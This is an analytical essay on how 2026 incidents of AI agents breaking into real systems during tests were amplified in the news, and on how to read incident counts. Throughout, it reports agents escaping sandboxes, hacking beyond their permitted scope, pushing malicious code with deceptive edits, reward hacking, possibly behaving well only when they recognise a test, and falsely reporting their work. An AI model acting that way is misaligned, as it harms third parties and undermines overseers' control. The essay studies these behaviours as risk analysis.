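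An event with high signal value can be a real warning even if it does little harm. An article from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, reported near-universal agreement among experts that Three Mile Island was not a serious accident, but called it a serious "screw-up". When engineers ran the accident's conditions through a simulator of the plant, the simulated core melted down completely. The article concluded that "awful things almost happened". People who worried about the next accident were responding to real information, though they may also have been worried already, because public opinion had begun to turn against nuclear power earlier in the 1970s.

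The Philadelphia tip also did little harm but had considerable signal value, because it showed that even a model doing a routine task could send false information to a public authority without its developer noticing right away.

### What the tests found

The first large test of the framework used a database of 128 hazard events, most of them from the previous ten years. Ortwin Renn and several others who had developed the framework compared the events' physical consequences with press coverage, public perceptions, and social and economic effects. An early report, *Social amplification of risk*, concluded that amplification substantially shaped the nature and size of those effects and was systematically related to the characteristics of the hazards. The fuller 1992 analysis, *The social amplification of risk*, found that people's perceptions and responses depended more on how many people were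 exposed to a hazard than on how many were injured or killed. If the same is true of AI, an agent that endangers thousands of people without hurting any of them may cause more concern than one that badly harms a single person.

These results are correlations. A serious event can produce heavy coverage, worry and economic loss without any one of them causing the others. The database also could not include hazards that nobody had noticed, so it is better evidence about amplification than about complete attenuation.

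Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, searched 17 national US news outlets for articles that contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "harm" or "threat". Most earlier studies had searched only for articles about one chosen scare, which makes any scare look important. Bryce and colleagues collected 271,854 articles from January 2000 to July 2021 and used software to sort them into 32 topics and seven broad categories. After correcting for seasons and long-term trends, they looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. They counted a story as a "signal event" if it had at least two such days within 30 days, with at least 15 articles on each.

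Only 14 events qualified, and they accounted for about 3% of the articles. Five concerned COVID-19, and the others included the Iraq War, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Coverage lasted 40 days on average and ranged from two to 169. The only technology story to qualify was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which killed its crew of seven. Data breaches at companies including Target, Yahoo and Equifax affected far more people, though less severely, and received only moderate coverage.

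The study shows which risks dominated the news, but not whether their coverage was proportionate to their harm. Bryce and colleagues didn't measure the harm each event did or what the public thought of it. COVID-19 killed hundreds of thousands of Americans during the period, so a huge increase in coverage was hardly disproportionate.

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, came closer to measuring the public's response, in this case to AI. They collected 56,468 articles about generative AI, which produces text and images, from the Korean web portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected the most-liked comments on each article, up to ten per article, for a total of 68,393. They used software to group the texts by topic, then scored how closely the language of each topic resembled descriptions of 22 known risks, treating 0.5 or more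 as meaningful.

News articles most closely matched cybersecurity, at 0.576, followed by misuse and disruption of industries. Comments most closely matched misuse, at 0.507, and the labour market was among the top five risks for comments but not for articles. The largest topics in both were commercial. They included business services, robots and semiconductors in the articles, and short selling and smartphones in the comments. Kim and Jung concluded that news coverage had only a limited influence on which risks the public discussed.

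That is a useful warning against assuming that readers fear whatever journalists emphasise, but the evidence is weak. Several of the differences are small, and three of the five highest scores for comments are below 0.5. Similar wording doesn't measure fear, and people who comment on news sites may differ from people who don't. Kim and Jung acknowledged that they had no fully objective measure of amplification, and that comments partly reflect the articles above them. Their data also end two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

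How much alarm an incident causes can also depend on what reporters learned from the last scandal. Rooke (2020), in *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, analysed 63,423 items from 1985 to 2017 and interviewed 20 journalists. The press amplified risk most heavily from 1995 to 2004. When the government admitted that "mad cow disease" could pass to humans, after years of assurances that it could not, newspapers that had campaigned on the issue felt vindicated, and reporters became more willing to challenge official reassurance about other technologies. After 2005, reporters relied more on academics and less on pressure groups, and their reporting became more tentative, though they still published a great deal about risk.

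### Amplified compared with what?

Critics say the framework describes more than it predicts. It includes so many stations and responses that it can fit almost any outcome. If a break-in causes panic, one can say it had high signal value, and if nobody cares, that some station attenuated it. Bryce and colleagues cite several researchers who found no clear criteria for deciding whether amplification had occurred.

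Kasperson and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework", not yet a full theory, and left open whether it would ever predict particular controversies. They intended it to connect explanations that psychologists, anthropologists and others had treated as rivals. Parts of it have also done better than the critics imply, since the ratings of dread and the database of 128 events both showed regular patterns. In a stricter test for AI, people would rate short descriptions of incidents for dread and unfamiliarity before the news broke, and researchers would then check whether the ratings predicted the later coverage and concern.

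The other main criticism is that the word "amplification" seems to presume a true level of risk that the public then exaggerates. Kasperson and colleagues rejected that reading, writing that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, because the social response helps determine a risk's size. An accident that destroys trust in a company does damage that a count of injuries leaves out. In their view, amplification can correct a technical assessment that was too narrow.

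Their reply works against anyone who equates risk with a number of deaths, but they still need a baseline. The same article describes the public's low interest in smoking as attenuation and warns of "underestimation and underresponse", which makes sense only against a baseline. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still contrasts the public's strong concern about some events with technical experts' view that those events were relatively minor.

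Concern about an event can be greater or less than its direct harm would explain. We can call the difference amplification or attenuation without deciding whether the concern is excessive. By that standard, the alarm over the 2026 break-ins was clearly amplified, because the direct harm was small. Whether it was exaggerated depends on how dangerous later systems will be, which we cannot determine from the harm done so far.

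### How serious harms go unnoticed

Kasperson and colleagues considered attenuation indispensable because people could not function if they worried about every danger they met in a day. But attenuation becomes harmful when it prevents people from protecting themselves. Their examples of this from the 1980s included smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon in houses, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic, in peanut butter.

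Attenuation can begin before journalists hear of a problem, and the same process can amplify another part of the danger. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because the public was very worried about them, although it knew that people were also breathing in significant amounts of the chemical from leaded petrol. Politicians, reporters and the public heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not the risk from air.

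Familiarity also makes a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues noted that direct experience can be reassuring, as it is for most drivers. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without trouble may reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to do anything dramatic tomorrow. But they learn little from that experience about rare failures, or about a slow loss of skill they would not notice in themselves.

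A big story can crowd out smaller ones. Bryce and colleagues found that coverage of the opioid crisis and of women's health declined as COVID-19 dominated the news, though neither problem had gone away. They believed they were the first to confirm empirically that this effect can last. The "rogue AI" stories of 2026 may have displaced reports of other AI harms in the same way, and a similar study could test this. It would need to search for AI harms in general, since a search for "rogue AI" would miss coverage of the other harms.

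Some diffuse AI harms do get reported. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 freely available articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An AI model identified the articles that described negative effects of AI and classified the risks involved. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received less attention.

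Audiences may hear about different AI risks depending on their country and the political leaning of their news outlets. Among the American outlets sampled, right-leaning ones gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones gave most to its socioeconomic and environmental effects. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were also much less prominent in Indian and Israeli outlets than in those of the other four countries. The sample excludes articles behind paywalls, so it may not represent newspapers that charge their readers.

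### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a small mistake on a form, and drove families deep into debt. Officials used a self-learning computer model to choose which claims to investigate, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. Investigative journalists helped expose the affair, according to Allaham and colleagues. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

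The Dutch affair did far more direct harm than any break-in during the summer of 2026, and the response in the Netherlands was also enormous. AI policy specialists elsewhere know the case well, but it never became a standard part of the popular story about dangerous AI. The framework suggests several reasons, though nobody has tested them by comparing coverage of the affair abroad with coverage of the break-ins.

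The harm in the affair built up letter by letter over years, in separate households, whereas agents broke into Hugging Face over a single July weekend. Foreign journalists had no single event to report until the government fell, and by then the news was a political crisis in which the computer model was a detail.

The model also did roughly what officials wanted by picking out claims for them to check. No AI system had escaped or deceived anyone. Strict repayment rules and officials who disbelieved parents did much of the damage, so the model's share of the harm is hard to determine. People who heard about the affair could see it as a case of unjust bureaucracy, a danger they already understood. For them it had little signal value about AI, although it showed clearly what can happen when an institution trusts a biased score.

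Dread was probably weaker too. Readers abroad who did not claim Dutch benefits were in no danger from the tax authority, whereas an agent loose on the internet might reach anybody. The victims were also poorly placed to raise the alarm. Many had low incomes or an immigrant background, and the authority had labelled them fraudsters, which gave others reason to doubt them. Lois Gibbs could go door to door at Love Canal and find neighbours with the same complaint, but these parents lived all over the country and often did not know that others had received the same letters.

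A simpler explanation is timing. The scandal broke before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject of news, and a similar affair today might attract much more foreign attention as a story about AI. It would still be harder to combine with the break-ins, in which a system disobeyed people, because the problem in the scandal was that people obeyed a system.

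## When are several incidents evidence of one danger?

It is sound to group several incidents together when they are evidence of something that could also cause trouble elsewhere. How easily they fit into one news story is a poor guide, because incidents that look alike may have unrelated causes, and a single flaw can produce incidents that look different.

Anyone who groups incidents together should first state the claim the incidents are meant to support. Much of the "rogue AI" coverage implied that AI agents are generally prone to pursuing tasks past the limits people have set. Another possible claim is that AI companies test their models carelessly. The same incidents may strongly support one of these claims and barely support the other.

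### Four questions

Several incidents are more likely to be evidence of one danger if they share a mechanism, meaning the steps that led from normal operation to trouble. For example, two server break-ins share a mechanism if each agent broke in because its task seemed impossible. A server break-in by an agent and a chatbot's encouragement of a delusion have different mechanisms, even if the agent and the chatbot use similar language models.

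Whether several incidents are evidence of one danger depends partly on whether a single fault or condition caused them. If one delivery of bad fuel stops five cars, that isn't evidence that five engines are faulty.

Several incidents are stronger evidence of one danger if people found them independently. When one discovery leads people to look for similar cases, old and new ones get reported together, so a cluster in the news may not reflect a cluster in events. The search also tends to turn up cases that resemble the first one, because those are the cases people are looking for.

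One test is whether a single, fairly specific remedy would have prevented all the incidents. Krueger's worldwide shutdown of advanced AI is too broad to help sort them, because it would have prevented every incident in this field, whatever its cause.

There is reason to treat incidents as one problem when they share a mechanism and a remedy, and to count them as fewer pieces of evidence when they share a cause or their discoveries were linked. All four can easily be true of the same incidents. They are then one problem, but a long list of them is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

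### Three incidents in odds

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents have a general weakness, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each incident is three times as likely if the weakness exists as it is if the weakness does not. Each independent incident then multiplies the odds by three.

| How the three incidents are related | Calculation | Odds of a general weakness | Probability |
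|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Partly the same cause | 1/9 × 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 | About 1 to 2 | 32% |
| All from one contractor's mistake | 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

If a contractor's mistake caused all three incidents, we would expect the second and third after the first, whether or not the weakness exists. They therefore multiply the odds that it exists by one, which leaves those odds unchanged. In the middle row, the mistake made the later incidents likely, and a general weakness would make them slightly more likely.

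These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 99 would reach only about 1 to 4 after three independent incidents. Two people can therefore read the same reports, give them the same weight and still disagree about whether the weakness exists.

Cases where an agent had the chance to go past its limits but stopped are evidence against the weakness. Suppose such restraint is half as likely if the weakness exists as if it doesn't. One case would then lower the odds that the weakness exists from 3:1 to 3:2.

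### One contractor, nine break-ins

Most of the year's known break-ins during tests trace back to Irregular, the firm whose machines were online by mistake. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. One model exploited a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that an Irregular spokesperson had confirmed the same security issues were behind Google's incidents and those of the other companies.

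The companies' own accounts describe nine such incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. If the odds of a general weakness start at 1 to 9, and each incident is three times as likely with the weakness as without it, treating all nine as independent gives final odds of 2,187 to 1. Counting them as one incident gives 1 to 3, which is much closer to being right.

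The discoveries were also linked. Anthropic began searching because of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and Irregular notified the other companies in late July. Cutting off internet access alone would have prevented all the incidents, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had done this for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them. The OECD's incident monitor sensibly puts the cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a single entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which attributes them to the same misconfigured test environment.

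The common cause is the main evidence for the claim that companies tested carelessly. Four leading developers relied on one contractor for dangerous tests, and they learned of the fault only in July, although the known break-ins began in January. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline was a matter of "basic control measures".

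The contractor's mistake put the models online, but it did not determine what they did next. The nine incidents therefore resemble an accidental experiment in which several models were exposed to the same fault. Sabin reported that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the systems it had entered as those of real companies, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 identified a real company in all four of its runs and kept attacking. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, which is one reason Anthropic finds that incident the least worrying of its four. Together, the incidents are somewhat stronger evidence of how models behave than a single incident would be, and some of that evidence is reassuring.

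A single stop is weak evidence, though. Anthropic's research model had also stopped once, but it stopped again in only about 5.5% of reruns, so Gemini may have stopped by chance.

### What recurs across companies

Without the Irregular cases, two serious incidents with different origins remain. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation before they attacked Hugging Face. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it discovered what they were doing through its own security monitoring. In both incidents, agents kept pursuing a task beyond its intended limits.

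Both incidents provide fewer separate pieces of evidence than their counts of agents and actions suggest. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together, and METR found that many took assignments from the same coordinating agent, so they count as one event. AISI wrote that the 19 unauthorised actions in its exercise "were not separate incidents". OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, so the two companies' models did not misbehave entirely independently. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, so the behaviour was not confined to a single run.

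A less famous case happened inside OpenAI, with no outside contractor. It is useful because the model, which was built for long tasks, had explicit instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could propose a code change publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

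Experiments can separate a model's tendencies from one contractor's mistake. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of AISI's exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. These results are the best evidence for a general weakness because Irregular's error could not have caused them.

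Anthropic ran its own simulations on eight Claude models. In a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, every model took a severely harmful action in some runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. Another set of tasks involved ordinary software and data engineering that the models could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. The share of runs in which they tried to get out ranged from zero for Claude Mythos 5.1 to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tendency extends beyond hacking tests, but it varies enormously, even between models from the same company.

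In a third simulation, none of the eight models carried out a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers had deliberately trained it in "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating too, so a similar flaw in how different companies train their models could explain similar behaviour. Unlike a badly configured test machine, this common cause would stay with the models in other work. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models behaved differently from one another in the sandbox tasks, but has not confirmed this.

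Results from simulations can be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about why newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic's explanation would mean the weakness is shrinking, but if the models were cautious only because they recognised a test, nobody yet knows whether it is.

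### Level 2

IST made the most systematic case for treating the incidents as evidence of one danger. Its 6 August analysis covered the attack on Hugging Face, the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed by then, and AISI's exercise. In all of them, IST found "unauthorized resource acquisition", meaning an agent obtained access or other resources beyond what its operators had allowed. The incidents also shared three enabling conditions: testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

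IST placed the incidents at Level 2 on a scale it had published in February. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies for detecting approaching threats. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The levels depend on where these signs appear and how often.

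| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
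| 5 | Controls fail, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

Level 2 is a moderate rating for behaviour that IST describes as sporadic. It is a reasonable reading of the scale, but people applying the same definitions could disagree. IST argued that the incidents had moved beyond testing, which is true of the systems the agents attacked but not of the agents. A strict reader might choose Level 1, although the incidents could still qualify for Level 2 as several findings that point to the same sign. Another reader could argue for a higher level, because IST identified three signs in AISI's case alone and the agent there had edited its posts to look harmless.

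The argument is strong because it relies on what the agents did rather than how many headlines they produced. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, also groups the cases by conduct, which he calls "genie behavior". The shared conditions also suggest a shared remedy. Isolation alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's agents defeated it, but live monitoring might have interrupted all of these incidents. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch attempts like those in its own break-ins.

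IST did not discount the cases from Irregular when it asked whether the clustering of incidents at two companies was a coincidence or a sign that models had crossed a shared threshold of ability. Another possibility is a shared supplier, which explains why Meta and Google soon joined the list. The threshold idea still has some support, because OpenAI said, as IST notes, that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up.

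### The case for keeping them apart

Anthropic argued in July that its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's, partly because its models did not have to break out of anything. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases that were not a controlled comparison. OpenAI likewise said the incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

Both companies had an interest in playing down the story, but the argument does not depend on trusting them. Testers had told the models to hack something and, in Irregular's tests, had wrongly told them that they were offline. Under those conditions, a well-behaved model might also attack the wrong company. If so, a general weakness would make each incident much less than three times as likely. If it made each incident only one and a half times as likely, even three independent incidents would raise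 the odds that the weakness exists from 1:9 to only 3:8.

This objection fits a model that made an honest mistake about its target, but Anthropic's reruns showed that it fits Mythos 5 poorly. It also does not explain why agents at OpenAI worked around the barriers between them. Anthropic itself gave up the view that its incidents were mainly operational failures.

The incidents and experiments together support a fairly narrow conclusion. Some advanced models from more than one company will go beyond a difficult task when they have the means, and will find reasons to continue. We can infer much less from them about ordinary use, where filters are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was outside testing, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use.

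### Misuse and harmful conversations

Attacks that people direct fit this pattern poorly. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. The danger in these cases is that a model serves the wrong person, and it could do great harm without ever exceeding its instructions. The remedies also differ, since banning the users responsible would not have kept a test machine offline.

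Misuse and the break-ins share some remedies. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked its three main break-ins, had they been on. Both also involve the same hacking skills, so they can reasonably appear together in an argument that models have become dangerous hackers, but not in an argument that models disobey.

Harms from companion chatbots have even less in common with the break-ins. The Florida lawsuit over Google's Gemini does not involve a contractor, an intrusion or a system that pursued a task past its limits, and the family learned of the death independently of OpenAI's announcement. Better protection for vulnerable users would not secure a test network. The lawsuit and the break-ins could both support a broader claim that companies release or test systems whose behaviour they cannot reliably predict. That claim may well be true,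 but it is too general to help anyone decide what to fix.

### Why a harmless incident can be informative

An incident that does no harm can still be evidence of danger. In AISI's exercise, a volunteer maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, and investigators found no resulting harm. Suppose maintainers catch such code nine times out of ten. That rate depends on the maintainers, not on whether AI agents have a general weakness, so a failed attempt should change the odds of a weakness by exactly as much as a successful one.

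One clear case can also refute a claim that something does not happen. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be told not to deceive people. After the exercise, it described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". If the maintainer had accepted the code, AISI would have learned the same thing about the agent, but the consequences would have been much worse.

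The incident that does the most harm may not be the most informative, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models show. Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact, but by September the company was most concerned about Mythos 5 because of how that model had reasoned. The amount of data an intruder obtains depends partly on what the victim stores and how well it is protected, so the Mythos 5 transcript was better evidence of what the model might do to somebody else.

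People may see more or less signal value in an event than it can support, and the four questions are a way to check. Waiting for serious harm would make the evidence more dramatic but not necessarily better. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scale's designers, says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. A warning is most useful before the problem becomes irreversible, when it may have done little damage.

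## Do rising incident counts show more danger or more attention?

In late August 2026, news sites reported that cases of AI systems escaping their users' control had almost doubled in a month. A count like this can rise because AI systems misbehave more often per use, because people use them more, or because people notice and report more of what was already happening. More use increases the total danger even if each use is no riskier, but more reporting alone does not.

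To distinguish more danger from more attention, researchers need an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the number of uses, tests or hours. None of the three main public counts has such a denominator, and they collect their cases in very different ways.

### The AI Incident Database

An event enters the AI Incident Database only if journalists cover it, someone submits the coverage and an editor processes it, as Booth (2026) explains in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also said that all the world's reporting captures only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. The incident count can therefore grow faster than the actual harm, even if it misses most of that harm.

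Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total passed the 2024 total by October. The editors number entries in order, so the entry numbers can be used to track later growth. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) listed entries 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, and his February 2026 roundup added 108 more. By mid-November 2026 the database had reached entry 1828.

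| Period | New entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

That makes 466 new entries in the year to July 2026, and the pace has since increased. But the table groups incidents by the date editors added them, not the date they happened. The batch for May to July includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023. Sorting the entries by incident date would only partly solve this, because editors keep finding old cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that past years' totals can change for this reason.

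The count also depends on what the editors choose to search for. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, mostly faked political videos. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports about the country's election led him to search local coverage and then work backwards. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. His search made the database more complete, but it also made the latest quarter look worse. The staff can do only a limited amount of this work because they annotate reports by hand and, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), have a tight budget.

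The database's rising total is also weak evidence that AI systems disobey people, because it consists mostly of fraud and fakery. Atherton put 27 of the 148 entries under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, and only 11 under AI agents and cybersecurity. Some of those 11 involved criminals using AI to attack people. The batch closed before the editors had processed the main disclosures of late July, so the next one probably contains more break-ins by agents.

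### The OECD's monitor

Software reads the news and writes the entries for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so editors' working hours don't limit its count. By 10 November 2026, the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from what the software accepts. Its entries for two days in November include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese components. The software labelled these as hazards, meaning they could plausibly lead to harm, and labelled job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident.

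News about an old incident can also produce an entry with a new date. On 10 November the monitor logged Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator as an incident, because the story mentioned an OpenAI agent's June breach of a government website. A chart of the entries by date would show an incident in November, although the breach happened in June.

OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is the monitor's entry for the August news that the Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 300 cases in a month. The monitor's software classed this news story as an AI incident in its own right. Its explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the Observatory had found no significant harm in most of its cases.

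The OECD offers one correction for attention. On its monitor's home page, it notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". Both can happen together. If incidents rise from 1,000 in 10,000 AI news events to 1,500 in 20,000, the count goes up by half but the share drops from 10% to 7.5%.

The falling share is evidence against the idea that AI news has focused steadily more on harm, but it is not evidence that AI has become safer. The denominator is news, including product launches and company results, so a busy year for investors would lower the share even if the number of accidents stayed the same. A rise in the share would be equally hard to interpret, since newsrooms that had taken up "rogue AI" as a theme would report more incidents even if no more had occurred.

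### Misbehaviour posted on X

The Loss of Control Observatory tries to avoid depending on journalists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of CLTR searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define in *Scheming in the wild* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They argued that news-based databases favour novel and emotional stories, especially those involving a death, and so miss technical cases in which AI agents deceive or disobey their users.

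The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, reduced these to 183,420 "incident reports". Claude Opus 4.6 then read each report along with any screenshots and scored it out of nine. Only 895 reports scored at least five, the level at which scheming or something related seemed more likely than an ordinary error. Merging reports of the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

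Almost three-quarters of these, 516, scored exactly five. A five could mean partial evidence, minor misbehaviour, or doubts about the report's credibility. A slightly stricter model would therefore have produced a much smaller total. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and Claude agreed with their joint scores at 0.77. This suggests that the scoring was reliable for the typical post, but 52 posts are too few to show whether Claude stayed equally strict as the kinds of misbehaviour people posted changed.

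The cases vary widely. A coding agent destroyed a live system containing two and a half years of student submissions. Another model failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. The only incident to score eight involved an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and no incident scored nine. The researchers called all of these "scheming-related" incidents, a category that includes misaligned behaviour an AI system doesn't try to hide. Newspapers later called the Observatory's cases "loss of control", which suggests something more dramatic than a coding assistant falsely claiming to have fixed a bug.

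### Did attention cause the increase?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first 32 days of their data with the last 32. Incidents rose almost fivefold, far more than day-to-day chance could explain. To see whether people were just talking more about AI misbehaviour, they also counted the reports that had passed the first filter and the posts that mentioned AI alongside any negative reaction.

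| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Incident reports | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 10,000 reports | 21 | 60 | 2.9 times |

If more talk about scheming fully explained the rise, incidents should have increased in proportion to reports, from 65 to about 111, but there were 319. General annoyance with AI explains even less of the rise. This comparison improves on counting news articles, and it makes this simple version of the attention explanation very unlikely.

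The remaining increase does not show that AI agents became more likely to scheme. Nobody knows how many hours people spent using agents in October or in March. If that number rose 2.9 times, it would account for the remaining increase. An hour with an agent would then be no riskier than before, although people would still face several times as many incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that more use of agents may explain some of the rise.

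Developers may also have become more likely to share the incidents they saw. Suppose that in October one in 50 developers who caught an agent deceiving them posted a screenshot, and that by March one in 17 did. The count of credible incidents would then be 2.9 times as high in March, even if agents behaved the same. Growth in the filtered reports would not reveal this change, because more than 99% of those reports never qualified as incidents, so their growth mostly measures other kinds of talk. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect "more attention and reporting on high-quality evidence".

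The timing suggests that publicity may have prompted some of the reports. Two of the winter's most famous cases, the agent that attacked the engineer and the one that deleted a Meta safety director's emails, both happened in February, during the last 32 days. Each gave developers a well-known example to compare with their own problems. The researchers counted each viral case only once, but that does not remove other incidents that people reported because they had read about a viral one.

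The correction could also be too strong. A real increase in scheming would make people talk more about scheming, so it may have caused some of the 1.7-fold growth in reports. Dividing by that growth would then hide part of the increase the researchers were trying to measure. Users also can't post on X about deception they don't notice, so this count might fall if agents became better at deceiving people.

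### The July record

*AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (The News International, 2026) reported that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned Daily News digest, gives the number as 306 and the increase as 93.67%, which would make June's total 158. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March.

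Both figures can be correct. The 319 incidents fell between 9 February and 12 March, so they were split across two calendar months, which may each have had fewer than July's 306. July would then be a record only among calendar months. The Observatory recorded an average of 9.9 incidents a day in July, the month that made headlines, and 10.0 a day in the earlier period, with a lull in between. Comparing July with June also makes the increase look larger. The News International puts the 2026 total at more than 1,600 by late August, or about 200 a month, so June was a quiet month.

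The other possible explanation is a change of method. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) defines an incident in nearly the same way as *Scheming in the wild*, and neither it nor The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) mentions any change in scoring. But both articles say monitoring began in November, whereas the published data begin on 12 October. A reporter may have simplified the date, or the Observatory may now use a different series.

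A Ukrainian report gives stronger evidence of a change. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), CLTR considered the last two months the highest on record. If those months were June and July, the old and new counts are inconsistent. February and March had 319 incidents between them, so at least one of those months had at least 160, more than June's 158. If the two record months were July and August, there is no contradiction. The Observatory could resolve this by publishing daily totals for the whole period, with every post scored in the same way.

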